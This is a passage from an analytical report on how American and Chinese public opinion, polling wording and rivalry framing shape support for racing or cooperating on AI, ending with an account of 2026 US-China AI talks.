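Among people who thought America was the stronger economy, 32% wanted friendly cooperation, compared with 23% of all respondents. Among those who thought China was stronger, 25% wanted China to actively limit American power, compared with 15% overall. If fear of falling behind were making people confrontational, one would expect the opposite. This is only a correlation, and education may explain part of it, since people with degrees were much more likely to see America as the stronger economy. But it suggests that content about American decline, such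 as the kill line videos, could encourage confrontation by making people more confident.

### AI in the polls

The published polls contain little about AI. CISS asked Chinese respondents to rate 17 possible threats to China. About 60% rated strategic competition with the United States as a high or very high threat, more than any other item, while 34% gave the same rating to the use of AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields, and 30% to uncontrolled general AI or superintelligence. When asked to choose the most important factor in relations with the United States, 52% chose trade and 8% chose technological competition.

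In the survey by Zeller and colleagues, 68% said the two countries had a common interest in technological innovation. These respondents might support joint AI safety rules, or they might want China to be able to buy American chips. None of these results shows whether Chinese people would rather win an AI race or slow it down by agreement.

### How caution affects the answers

People in China have reasons to be careful when a stranger asks about politics. Researchers can estimate how much this affects survey answers with a list experiment. One random group sees a list of harmless statements, and each person says only how many they agree with. Another group sees the same list plus a sensitive statement. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.6, about 60% agree with the sensitive statement, and nobody has had to say whether they do. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg used this method in China and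 reported in 2019 that support for the government was about 25 percentage points lower than when they asked directly.

Questions about the United States are less dangerous than questions about the party, and Smeltz, Kafura and colleagues say in *Chinese Public Divided on Whether Beijing Should Seek Shared Leadership* that they limited their survey to foreign policy for that reason. Caution could still push respondents towards the official line, which is that the United States is trying to hold China back but that the two countries should cooperate. The survey may therefore overstate both the share who see containment (79%) and the share who see a common interest in technology (68%). Worry about uncontrolled AI is also a safe answer, because Xi has called for AI safeguards.

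Censorship also affects what people believe. Someone who has seen only hostile coverage of American chip controls can answer a pollster honestly and still give Beijing's view.

### Whether news and events change opinion

CISS's 2025 survey included an experiment in which some people read positive news about trade with the United States, some read negative news, some read neutral news and a control group read nothing. They then rated the United States out of 100. The control group averaged 40.67, the negative group 35.27, the positive group 48.05 and the neutral group 49.82. Reading a few reports seems to have moved opinion by 5 to 9 points, and neutral reports raised ratings about as much as positive ones. That could be because the news people usually see about America is so hostile that even a neutral report improves their opinion.

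In the experiment, the control group was less willing to study, work or live in America than any other group, including people who had just read negative news. This suggests treating the results cautiously, because the groups may have differed before they read anything.

A real event had a similar effect during the phone poll. Before the two governments announced a tariff truce on 12 May 2025, 13% of respondents called the United States a friend, and afterwards 20% did. Support for a policy of friendly cooperation rose from 18% to 28%. The whole poll had about 1,000 respondents, so the rise from 13% to 20% is only slightly larger than chance could easily produce. Some people may also have taken the truce as a sign that a friendly answer was now acceptable.

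Neither result shows what happens when someone corrects a false belief about America, and the closest research concerns other beliefs. Haifeng Huang reported in 2015 that many Chinese people overestimated living conditions abroad, and that correcting them improved their opinion of China. Yuyu Chen and David Yang (2019) gave Beijing university students free tools to get around censorship. Access alone changed almost nothing, because few students looked for foreign news. Students who were temporarily paid to read it kept reading afterwards, and their political views changed. A correction on an American website would probably reach few of the people who saw the London clip.

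Polls suggest that the Chinese public would tolerate a firm line in a dispute. The Carter Center's *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* reports that people are willing to make sacrifices if a new trade war starts. In an earlier poll, the Carter Center (2025) found that 79.7% would keep China's border claims against India even at the risk of conflict. However, Zeller, Sexton and Liu found that the public is ambivalent about using force against Taiwan (*Chinese Public Ambivalent on Use of Force Against Taiwan*, 2026).

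Experiments on crises suggest that leaders have more room for restraint than those figures imply. Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe reported in 2019 that Chinese respondents disapproved more of inaction if the government had explicitly threatened force, but approved of vague tough talk even when no action followed. This fits Quek and Johnston's finding that a good justification makes concessions more popular. Both studies were about territory, which may matter more to people than AI does.

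### Whether the two publics mirror each other

In the summer of 1960 Urie Bronfenbrenner, an American psychologist who spoke Russian, travelled around the Soviet Union talking to people he met. In a 1961 article he reported that their picture of America was close to the American picture of the Soviet Union. Each side thought the other was the aggressor, with an untrustworthy government that deceived its people and that most of them did not really support.

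According to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations*, 79% of Chinese respondents say the United States is trying to contain China, and 78% of Americans say China wants to play a dominant role in the world. CISS's 2024 survey found that Chinese respondents' negative attitudes were directed at the American government, not at ordinary Americans.

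Smeltz, Kafura and colleagues asked Chinese respondents what role China should play, and 41% chose a dominant role, 48% shared leadership and 11% no leadership role. The Chicago Council compares that 41% with its 78% figure for Americans, which makes Americans look badly mistaken. But China's leaders could want dominance even if most of its citizens do not.

Americans have become less likely to call China an enemy since 2024, while Chinese people became more likely to call the United States a threat during late 2025. Zeller told an audience in March 2026 that the Chinese public believes it lives in a "G2 world" of two equal powers and expects Americans to accept this, according to The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won't retreat from US trade war* (2026). But both publics think trade and international engagement benefit their own country, according to parallel surveys by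 Smeltz and Dong in *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do*.

Comparing the two publics further is difficult because pollsters have rarely asked them the same question at the same time. Pew found that 28% of Americans call China an enemy, and the Carter Center found that 73% of Chinese people call the United States a security threat. These figures don't show that Chinese people are more than twice as hostile, because "enemy" is a stronger term than "security threat". Mutual suspicion also doesn't show that both sides are wrong. For a trust dilemma over AI, the most useful question would be whether people expect the other country to hold back if theirs did, but pollsters don't seem to have asked both publics this.

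## Whether fear of a rival raises support for racing on AI

Public opinion can push governments towards an AI race only if people who see more danger in a rival also want their own country to speed up. Most of the evidence on this comes from the United States. Large majorities of Americans want their country to lead in AI, but similar majorities choose safety rules over speed when pollsters make them pick. Mentioning a rival moves some of them towards speed, but in these polls it has produced a majority for building only when the question was about weapons.

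### How much Americans want to lead

In June 2026, 43% of Americans told Pew Research Center that it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. Another 34% called it somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too important or not important at all. The question did not mention any downsides of leading.

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a spring 2025 survey in which 2,000 adults rated the importance of US leadership from 0 to 10, where 10 meant it was critical to the national interest. The most common answer was 10, at 37%, and 72% chose 6 or higher. Pew probably found much the same attitude, since 77% of its respondents chose "somewhat important" or a stronger answer. RAND called its result a "resounding yes" to whether Americans see AI as a contest the country must win. That overstates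 the answers, because respondents did not have to say what they would give up to win.

RAND then examined whether rivalry with China or hope for the technology lay behind the answers. When it asked how concerned people would be if China became the world leader, the pattern was almost identical, with 38% choosing 10 and 72% choosing 6 or higher. RAND also compared people by how familiar they said they were with AI applications such as ChatGPT and self-driving cars. After adjusting for age, sex and education, it found that people who said they were more familiar with these applications cared more about American leadership but were about as worried as everyone else by a Chinese lead. RAND concluded that many people want America to lead because they see opportunities in the technology, and that worry about a Chinese lead comes from their broader view of China.

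That inference is reasonable but indirect. People who call themselves familiar with AI may simply like it, and someone can want the benefits and fear China at the same time. A more direct test would be whether the people most worried about a Chinese lead also most want an American lead, but RAND's article doesn't report this.

Pew's figures allow a rough check on a different idea, that feeling behind makes people want to lead.

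| | Say China is ahead in AI | Say US lead is extremely or very important |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 30% | 54% |
| Democrats | 43% | 34% |
| Men | 31% | 50% |
| Women | 41% | 36% |

The groups more likely to think China is ahead care less about leading. Hostility towards China matches the wish to lead more closely. In a May survey of 1,000 people by American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank, the share who saw China as a rival or adversary exceeded the share who saw it as an ally or potential partner by 62 points among Republicans and 24 among Democrats. The gap was 60 points among baby boomers and 22 in Generation Z. Pew found a similar age difference in the wish to lead, from 56% of people aged 65 and over to 26% of those under 30.

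These are only correlations, and Republicans also keep hearing from their own president that the country is in a race. Tracking answers to the same question over time would be more informative. The share of Americans who call China an enemy has fallen since 2024, so if hostility were the main reason for wanting to lead in AI, support for leading should have fallen too. No pollster seems to have asked about AI leadership in the same words often enough to check.

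### What people choose when leading has a cost

Leading in AI and making it safe both sound good, so most people support both until a question makes them choose. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a Gallup survey from spring 2025 in which 79% thought it important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries. The survey also found that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, while 9% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. At least 59% (79 + 80 − 100) must have both thought a US lead important and wanted to keep the rules.

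Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded to continue the work of the national security commission he had chaired. The project wants America to win, so it had little reason to tilt the question towards caution. But respondents were told only that AI would develop more slowly, not that another country might pull ahead.

A poll of 2,702 registered voters by the firm Change Research in April 2026 did include that trade-off. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if that meant potentially giving up the lead to China. The article gives no percentages, so the majority could be narrow or large. More Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. That seems weaker than the firm's result from March 2025, when a majority in each party preferred stricter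 rules even if American companies became less competitive globally. Naming China may have reduced Republican support, or opinion may have changed during the year. Most voters in the 2025 survey also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress.

The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for a more cautious approach, has asked this kind of question repeatedly. In its June 2024 poll of 1,040 people, according to TIME, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The careful option was described as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so a voter could choose it out of fear of China. When the poll asked how the US should use an advantage, half of voters wanted to stop any country from building powerful AI, and 23% wanted to build as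 fast as possible to outpace China.

### How wording moves the result

*AI Toplines* (2026) gives the wording of the AI Policy Institute's next major poll on the subject, an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. For one question, respondents read that some leaders wanted to help American companies innovate quickly and stay ahead of foreign competitors, while some officials feared the security risks of releasing the most advanced models without review. Asked to choose, 69% preferred a focus on safety review and 19% a focus on "AI opportunity".

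Asked in the same poll which goal mattered more in AI policy, 71% of voters chose keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining its strategic advantage, while 17% chose giving developers the freedom to innovate. The same voters ranked safety review above staying ahead of competitors, and strategic advantage above freedom for companies, by nearly the same margins. Campaigners for or against an AI race could each quote one of these results accurately.

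The question about strategic advantage didn't offer safety as an alternative. It also combined two goals, and a voter could want to keep American AI out of enemy hands without wanting to develop it faster. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) lists the proposal in the question among the oversight measures that Republicans support, but a lobbyist for faster development could count the same answers as support for the race.

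The alternative offered can matter even more than the policy itself. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose a temporary ban on building systems more powerful than today's, but only 21% chose it when the alternative was mandatory safety and security standards. Support for some form of federal oversight varied less, from 59% to 78% across eight wordings. It was lowest when the question included critics' warning that government testing would slow American AI development. That warning seems to have reduced the majority without eliminating it, though the institute wrote all eight questions and chose which objections voters heard.

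Republicans favor or oppose working with other countries depending on the question. In a May 2026 survey of 1,002 registered voters by Fox News (2026), six in ten Republicans wanted the US to act independently of other countries on AI regulation. In the institute's poll a month later, 49% of Republicans supported shared international safety standards and 33% opposed them, even after reading the objection that China would keep developing AI without restrictions. In its question, the institute compared the standards to agreements on nuclear technology and aviation safety, and mentioned coordinating with allies. It also let people say they weren't sure, whereas nearly everyone in the Fox News poll picked a side.

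Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports on a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of actors, musicians, writers and others whose work AI threatens. More people backed AI safeguards and copyright protection than thought it important for America to lead China in technology. As far as the report shows, people rated these aims separately, so the poll doesn't show which aim they would give up for the other.

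Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, tested a slogan about winning rather than a policy. They work with the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes federal limits on state AI laws. In January 2026 they showed almost 6,200 voters unattributed quotations from public figures, including David Sacks's call to "do everything we can to help our companies win" by cutting red tape. About 35% agreed, 21% disagreed, and the other 44% had no clear view. A quotation from Pope Leo XIV asking AI's builders to cultivate moral judgement got 60% agreement. The Sacks quotation doesn't mention China, so the result may understate support for the slogan when it names a rival.

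Toscano and Stone also ran a randomised test in which each respondent considered a candidate with a given party and position on AI, and said whether it would make them more or less likely to vote for that person. Supporting company liability for harm to children helped candidates of both parties. Republicans nationwide were close to neutral about candidates who would limit state AI laws or speed up permits for power stations serving data centres. None of the positions came with the argument that America must beat China, the kind of message that Leading the Future's committees pay to broadcast.

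### What changes when the question mentions a rival

Three polls first asked about AI development without mentioning a rival, then asked again with one.

| Poll | Question | No rival mentioned | Rival mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings (2018), 2,000 internet users | Should the US develop AI for warfare? | 30% yes, 39% no | 45% yes, 25% no |
| America's New Majority Project, undated | Should policy allow rapid AI development or limit it? | 19% rapid, 66% limit | 33% rapid, 50% limit |
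| Vigers and Lall, in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, 2025 | Should the US develop AI-enabled autonomous weapons? | 39% support, 48% oppose | 53% support, 32% oppose |

Support for building AI weapons rose by 14 or 15 points each time. Strong support doubled in the Gallup poll that Vigers and Lall describe. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* reports that 25% of the poll's 3,128 respondents strongly supported AI weapons if another country was building them, up 13 points. The headline mentions China, but Gallup asked about other nations in general.

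The New Majority poll is probably from 2023 or soon after, since its published summary discusses how the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights might inspire future laws. New Majority is a conservative polling project associated with Newt Gingrich, the former Republican Speaker of the House. Besides hearing that China might lead, respondents considered whether Chinese Communist Party leadership in AI was a greater danger than rapid development at home, and 43% said it was. After considering the threat, one person in seven had moved to favouring rapid development, but half still wanted limits.

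The New Majority and Brookings polls asked the same people both versions of the question, and the Gallup poll seems to have done so too. This is a weaker design than random assignment. Someone who has just opposed AI weapons and then hears "what if other countries build them first?" can guess that the pollster expects a change, and some people will change their answer to match. Others will keep their first answer to avoid looking inconsistent, which biases the result in the opposite direction. Random assignment avoids both problems because each person answers only one version.

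The 14-point increase may also reflect little change in people's beliefs. In the Gallup survey, 87% thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the US within two decades, yet only 39% supported AI weapons before a follow-up question raised the possibility of others building them first. Many of those who changed their answer probably already believed in the danger, and the follow-up reminded them of it. If so, an advert about China could raise support for racing just by reminding people of the rival, without changing their beliefs. That support could also fade when the reminders stop.

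Even if the whole 14 points came from a change in belief, a video that convinced 5 people in 100 that a rival was building AI weapons would raise support for American ones by only about 0.7 points (0.05 × 14).

### Zhang and Dafoe's arms race experiment

The most detailed randomised test of race talk is now old. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 American adults through the polling firm YouGov in June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT. They registered their analysis in advance. Everyone read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, with the US and China investing billions in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda and military command. One group then went straight to the questions. The others first read one of three short news articles:

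- A nationalist article argued that the US should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior National Security Council official.
- An article on the risks warned that the arms race could make a catastrophic war more likely, and quoted Elon Musk.
- An article on common humanity gave the same warning and quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Everyone then rated their agreement with two statements. One was that the US should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this might worsen the arms race. The other was that the US should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if it had to give up some of its advantages.

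On average, people weakly agreed both with investing more in military AI and with cooperating. Their answers to the two questions were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), and 29% of those who agreed with cooperating also agreed with investing more. This suggests that people don't divide neatly into racers and cooperators, and that a forced choice creates part of the division it measures.

Only the Musk article noticeably changed preferences, by lowering support for military investment. The Center for the Governance of AI's online chapter, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, reports that the article cut agreement by 27%, while the report's summary calls the decrease slight. Most likely, the 27% is really a drop of about 0.27 points on the agreement scale. The result needs replicating, because the Hawking article gave the same warning and had no clear effect. Testing three articles on two statements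 also makes six comparisons. If they were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be about a quarter (1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26).

The nationalist article did not raise support for racing, but this is only limited evidence that talk of a Chinese threat has no such effect, because the comparison group had also read that an arms race was beginning. The experiment tested whether a patriotic quotation adds anything once people have heard the race narrative, not what the narrative itself does. With 2,000 people split across four groups, it could also have missed a small effect.

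Zhang and Dafoe randomly assigned respondents to rate either American or Chinese AI research. About 46% rated American research as above average or best in the world, compared with 52% for Chinese research. So Americans already leaned slightly towards seeing China as stronger in 2018, although the researchers considered the US one of two world leaders by almost any measure. They warned that exaggerating Chinese capability could worsen tensions, and suggested testing how accurate information about both countries would change opinion.

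### Newer experiments on weapons

Researchers have since randomised information about rivals mainly in studies of autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a person approving each attack. DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025, *AI on the Battlefield?*) surveyed 2,500 Americans and told some of them that rivals or allies were already developing lethal autonomous weapons. This raised support for the weapons but did not change support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield, which agrees with Zhang and Dafoe's finding that the two attitudes are largely separate.

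The result confirms the direction of the Gallup and Brookings shifts with a stronger design. It also agrees with an earlier experiment by the political scientist Michael Horowitz. *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Horowitz, 2016) reports that, compared with an unframed question, support rose when the framing made the weapons seem more necessary, for example because they would protect American troops. Horowitz later told an audience that people's moral qualms went away when they heard that adversaries already had the technology, according to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*. That overstates the effect, since 32% of Gallup's respondents still opposed the weapons after hearing the version of the question that mentioned rivals.

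Charli Carpenter, whose own survey had found widespread opposition to autonomous weapons, criticised the 2016 study for testing only arguments that favour them. Horowitz accepts that no version of the study had the weapons performing definitively worse than ordinary ones, and says this was because respondents were already hostile to them at baseline. A more general defence is that most people know little about such weapons, so their answers depend on what they have just heard. The same reasoning would apply to frightening claims about China and to warnings about killer robots.

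There doesn't seem to be a similar experiment on general AI that compares people who have heard that China is racing with people who have heard nothing about a rival. So the evidence on civilian AI comes from polls that asked the same people twice and from a 2018 experiment in which everyone had heard about the race.

### What predicts support for military AI in nine countries

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, examined the attitudes behind support for military AI. In January 2026, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people for the study in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six uses of military AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses ranged from analysing satellite images of supply routes to a defence system that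 finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

The researchers averaged the six ratings and estimated how much that average rose or fell with each attitude, holding the other attitudes constant. They also measured the attitudes on seven-point scales.

| Someone who scores one point higher on... | ...rates military AI this much higher or lower |
|---|---|
| Belief that AI benefits society | +0.45 |
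| Willingness to use military force | +0.17 |
| Belief that AI is risky for society | +0.10 |
| Confidence in international rules | +0.10 |
| Trust in major powers | −0.02 |
| Moral opposition to machines killing unaided | −0.01 (no clear link) |

A person two points more positive about AI's benefits would rate military AI about 0.9 points higher, compared with about 0.3 points higher for a person two points more hawkish. General attitudes to AI predict support better than geopolitical outlook does, which resembles RAND's finding about American leadership. Moral opposition to killer robots mattered only for the fully autonomous lethal system, the least popular use in all nine countries.

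The trust question is directly relevant to perceived intent because it asked how far people trust China, Russia and the United States to behave responsibly in the world. Jungherr and colleagues found no clear link between distrust of China and support for military AI in any country, including the United States and Taiwan. Distrust of Russia was associated with more support in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, but the coefficients were no larger than 0.05. These figures may understate the role of distrust, because if distrust of China makes people more willing to use force in general, that effect would be included in the model's estimate for hawkishness.

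Jungherr and colleagues predicted that people who see AI as risky would oppose military AI, and found the reverse. One explanation they offer is that if AI is dangerous and other countries will have it anyway, going without it looks worse, which is also the logic of an arms race. Another is that people who think AI will matter a great deal rate both its benefits and its risks highly. Because the survey measured everything at once, it can't separate these explanations.

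The Chinese public doesn't seem especially restrained in its support for weapons. Average support for the six uses was higher in China and Taiwan than in Europe. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, from the Peace Research Center Prague, describes a separate experiment in which Chinese respondents supported autonomous weapons more than Americans, Brazilians and Germans did. Yet *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, among seven countries, agreement that AI requires regulation was highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States. Chinese respondents may have answered cautiously, since a strong military and regulated AI are both official policy. None of these studies asked Chinese people to choose between safety and staying ahead of America.

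### Whether capability or intent does the work

No study has separately varied how strong and how hostile a rival looks, then measured support for racing. Indirect evidence suggests that the rival's apparent strength matters more when the race is over weapons and, less certainly, that its apparent hostility matters more when the race is over general AI.

Public support for building AI weapons seems to depend more on whether another country is building them than on which country it is. Brookings asked about "adversaries" and Gallup about other nations, and support shifted by nearly the same amount in both polls, though they were seven years apart and used different samples. DiGiuseppe and colleagues found more support when people heard that rivals or allies were building the weapons, and an ally presumably poses no threat. People may dislike being behind any country, or a weapon may seem less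 shocking once friendly countries have it.

The Prague experiment varied whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state, and found no significant difference in support for using autonomous weapons. Both enemies were hostile, though, so this doesn't show that hostility is irrelevant.

For general AI, the evidence that a rival's perceived intent drives support for racing is correlational. Republicans and older people are the most hostile to China and the most eager to lead in AI, while Democrats and women are more likely to think that China is ahead but care less about it. The New Majority poll can't separate capability from intent because its prompt combined them. It described the Chinese Communist Party becoming the world leader in AI, which is a claim about capability, but the party's name alone would suggest hostility to most Americans.

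If this division is right, the flattering videos that Incerti and colleagues tested would do little to build support for AI weapons, even though they made China look more advanced. The videos showed trains and electric cars, while the people who changed their answers in the polls were reacting to other countries' weapons. The fake clips of Chinese robots firing machine guns would be more likely to increase support.

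### Why weapons and general AI differ

Support for AI weapons rose 14 points, from 39% to 53%, giving it a majority. Support for rapid AI development rose by the same amount, from 19% to 33%, but was still well below the 50% who wanted limits.

Part of the gap comes from the different purposes of military and civilian AI. A country without AI weapons might be unable to counter an enemy that has them, so a rival's progress is a direct reason to build them. A rival's better chatbot is a less obvious threat, and domestic safety rules protect people from risks that exist whether or not China is ahead. Support may also depend on who builds the AI. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, 49% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in the US military to develop AI in the public interest, more than had that much confidence in technology companies.

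Support for weapons also depends on what "developing" means. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a February survey that mentioned no rival, in which 49% supported researching AI-controlled weapons without deploying them and 21% favoured deployment. In total, 70% accepted at least research, compared with the 39% who supported development in Gallup's plain question. Some people who opposed development in Gallup's poll may have objected to using the weapons but been willing to keep them in reserve.

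Many people who would match a rival's weapons would prefer that nobody had them. The University of Maryland gave respondents arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, including that it could give an advantage to enemies that use them. Afterwards, 74% favoured the treaty, with an international agency to enforce it, down from 81% in 2024. Support was similar among Republicans (75%) and Democrats (77%).

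## Whether public opinion stops governments from cooperating on AI

Majorities already support AI safety rules and a treaty on autonomous weapons, so a government that wanted to limit AI together with a rival could cite public support. It might still hold back if it expected voters to punish the leader who signed an agreement. Political scientists have described two ways this can happen, but they also have good evidence that voters often take their views from the leaders they are supposed to restrain.

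### How voters can restrain a leader

Audience costs are the support a leader loses by making a public commitment and then backing away from it. James Fearon brought the idea into the study of international crises in 1994. A threat that would be embarrassing to abandon is more believable, so audience costs can help a country in a standoff. In AI policy, they could make a deal harder to reach. A president who has told the country it must win the race might look weak by agreeing to slow down, even if the agreement was good.

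Michael Tomz tested the idea in a 2007 survey experiment with Americans. Participants read about a country that invaded its neighbour. In one version the president stayed out, and in the other the president threatened to use force and then did nothing, so the invasion ended the same way. Disapproval of the president was about 16 points higher after the empty threat.

Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger argued in 2016 that this comparison mixes two complaints, one about making a threat and the other about failing to carry it out. In a made-up example, 60% approve of a president who stays out, 50% approve of one who threatens and then fights, and 40% approve of one who threatens and backs down. Tomz's method would report an audience cost of 20 points, but only 10 of those points come from breaking a promise. The other 10 come from people who disliked the threat itself. Kertzer and Brutger's experiment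 found both complaints, and which one mattered more depended on who was in the audience. So a president who talked less about winning might please some voters who disliked such talk.

Historians and case-study researchers are more doubtful that audience costs matter outside surveys. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard (2011) concluded that leaders rarely make threats they can't get out of, and that the public cares more about the policy than about consistency. Marc Trachtenberg (2012) studied about a dozen crises between great powers and found little sign that audience costs decided any of them. Leaders can also explain a change of course. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz (2012) found that a president who backed down because of new information lost less support, which agrees with what Quek and Johnston found in China. An AI accident would clearly count as new information.

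Voters can also punish a leader for the policy itself, whatever the leader had promised. The best evidence that politicians fear this comes from a 2020 study by Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo. They presented members of Israel's parliament with a hypothetical crisis and randomly varied what they read about public opinion. The members were more willing to use force when they read that the public favoured it, and they expected serious consequences for going against the public. That fear may be part of why mentioning China helps a proposal get through Washington, as Samm Sacks described.

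Military crises make the front page, but most voters won't hear about the terms of an AI dialogue. Voters can punish a government at the polls only if they are already paying attention or an opponent has the money to get their attention. The paid campaigns about China could draw that attention.

Chinese leaders don't face competitive elections, but Weeks argued in 2008 that many autocrats can still incur audience costs, because other elites can see a leader back down and remove him. This probably constrains Xi less on AI than it might on Taiwan, because he has said publicly that AI must stay under human control, and a safety agreement would follow through on that position.

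### Whether voters follow instead

If Zaller is right that people mostly follow politicians on their own side, a leader who wants a deal can create support for one. Gabriel Lenz tested a version of this in *Follow the Leader?* (2012), using repeated surveys of the same people. When voters learned where their preferred candidate stood on an issue, they seldom changed candidates and more often changed their minds about the issue.

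People don't simply absorb what leaders tell them, however. They also apply general attitudes, such as their views on the use of force, to new cases. Kertzer and Thomas Zeitzoff (2017) ran five survey experiments on foreign policy and found that cues from ordinary peers were at least as strong as those from political elites. A feed full of other people's reactions to Chinese robots might therefore influence opinion even if no politician mentioned them.

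Republicans have not fully followed Trump on AI. The White House rejects global governance of AI, but in the AI Policy Institute's June poll more Republicans supported shared international safety standards than opposed them. Republican views of China also did not soften at the same time as Trump's. Both findings suggest that a president can influence his party's voters but could not persuade them to accept every position he takes.

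### Who can make a deal more easily

An old saying holds that only Nixon could go to China, because nobody could accuse such a committed anti-communist of being soft. Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks tested this idea with survey experiments in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019). They described presidents with hawkish or dovish records who either did or did not pursue reconciliation with a rival. Respondents trusted the reconciliation more when a hawk pursued it, and they saw the hawk as more moderate afterwards. Hawks had the advantage whether the attempt succeeded or failed.

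Dovish presidents may have to make concessions to win approval for arms control that hawkish presidents can avoid. Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz (2018) use the term "ratification premium" for the extra military spending or other concessions that a president gives sceptical legislators in return for votes on arms control. When Barack Obama wanted the Senate to approve the New START nuclear treaty with Russia in 2010, his administration promised more than $80 billion over ten years to modernise the nuclear weapons complex. A dovish president who wanted an AI treaty might have to promise money for military AI, which could undo part of what the treaty achieved.

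By this logic, Trump is well placed to make an agreement with China, because he started two trade wars with it and talks constantly about winning. If public opinion were the main obstacle, 2026 would have been a good year for an AI deal.

### What the two governments did in 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, when relations were tense. According to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026), the United States had just imposed sanctions on three Chinese firms whose satellite imagery helped Iran strike American forces. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had also written a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies.

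The two governments nevertheless announced a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability". Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026) points out that they meant different things by it. The White House promoted practical deals, while Beijing promoted a doctrine. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) counted few major new deals. A more hopeful article from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) credited the summit with bringing AI into a more pragmatic strategic dialogue. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists on technology ties were unsure whether the newly announced channels would prove useful.

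In July, Reuters reported that the US and Chinese governments were planning talks on AI. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators told their domestic audience that the talks were a sign that Washington feared losing the AI race. This account helps a government that wants to talk, because it presents cooperation as the other side's concession.

Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the second day, Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took this as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. Xi spoke about keeping AI under human control. Afterwards, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a regular "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which uses Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents.

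Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it wasn't clear which incidents would justify using the incident channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The governments publicly used different names for the dialogue. The White House announced that both had agreed to use "super intelligence", as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, but *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, calls it a dialogue on artificial intelligence. The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Kratsios soon wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

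According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the plans became more specific in November, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in New York that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Six days later, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, with new limits that cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) describes the new rules as limiting several countries' ability to provide that access.

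Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Earlier that day Trump had told the other leaders that AI was almost completely good, had some bad elements that needed careful managing, and should not face rules that would stifle it. Reports differ on which rules he rejected. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which used press pool reports, reports that he opposed "robust regulation". The Turkish state agency Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) translates the phrase as "globalist regulation", which would mean he opposed only international rules rather than strict rules of any kind. "Globalist" is closer to what Kratsios had written in September, and Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) also describes the speech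 as a rejection of global rules.

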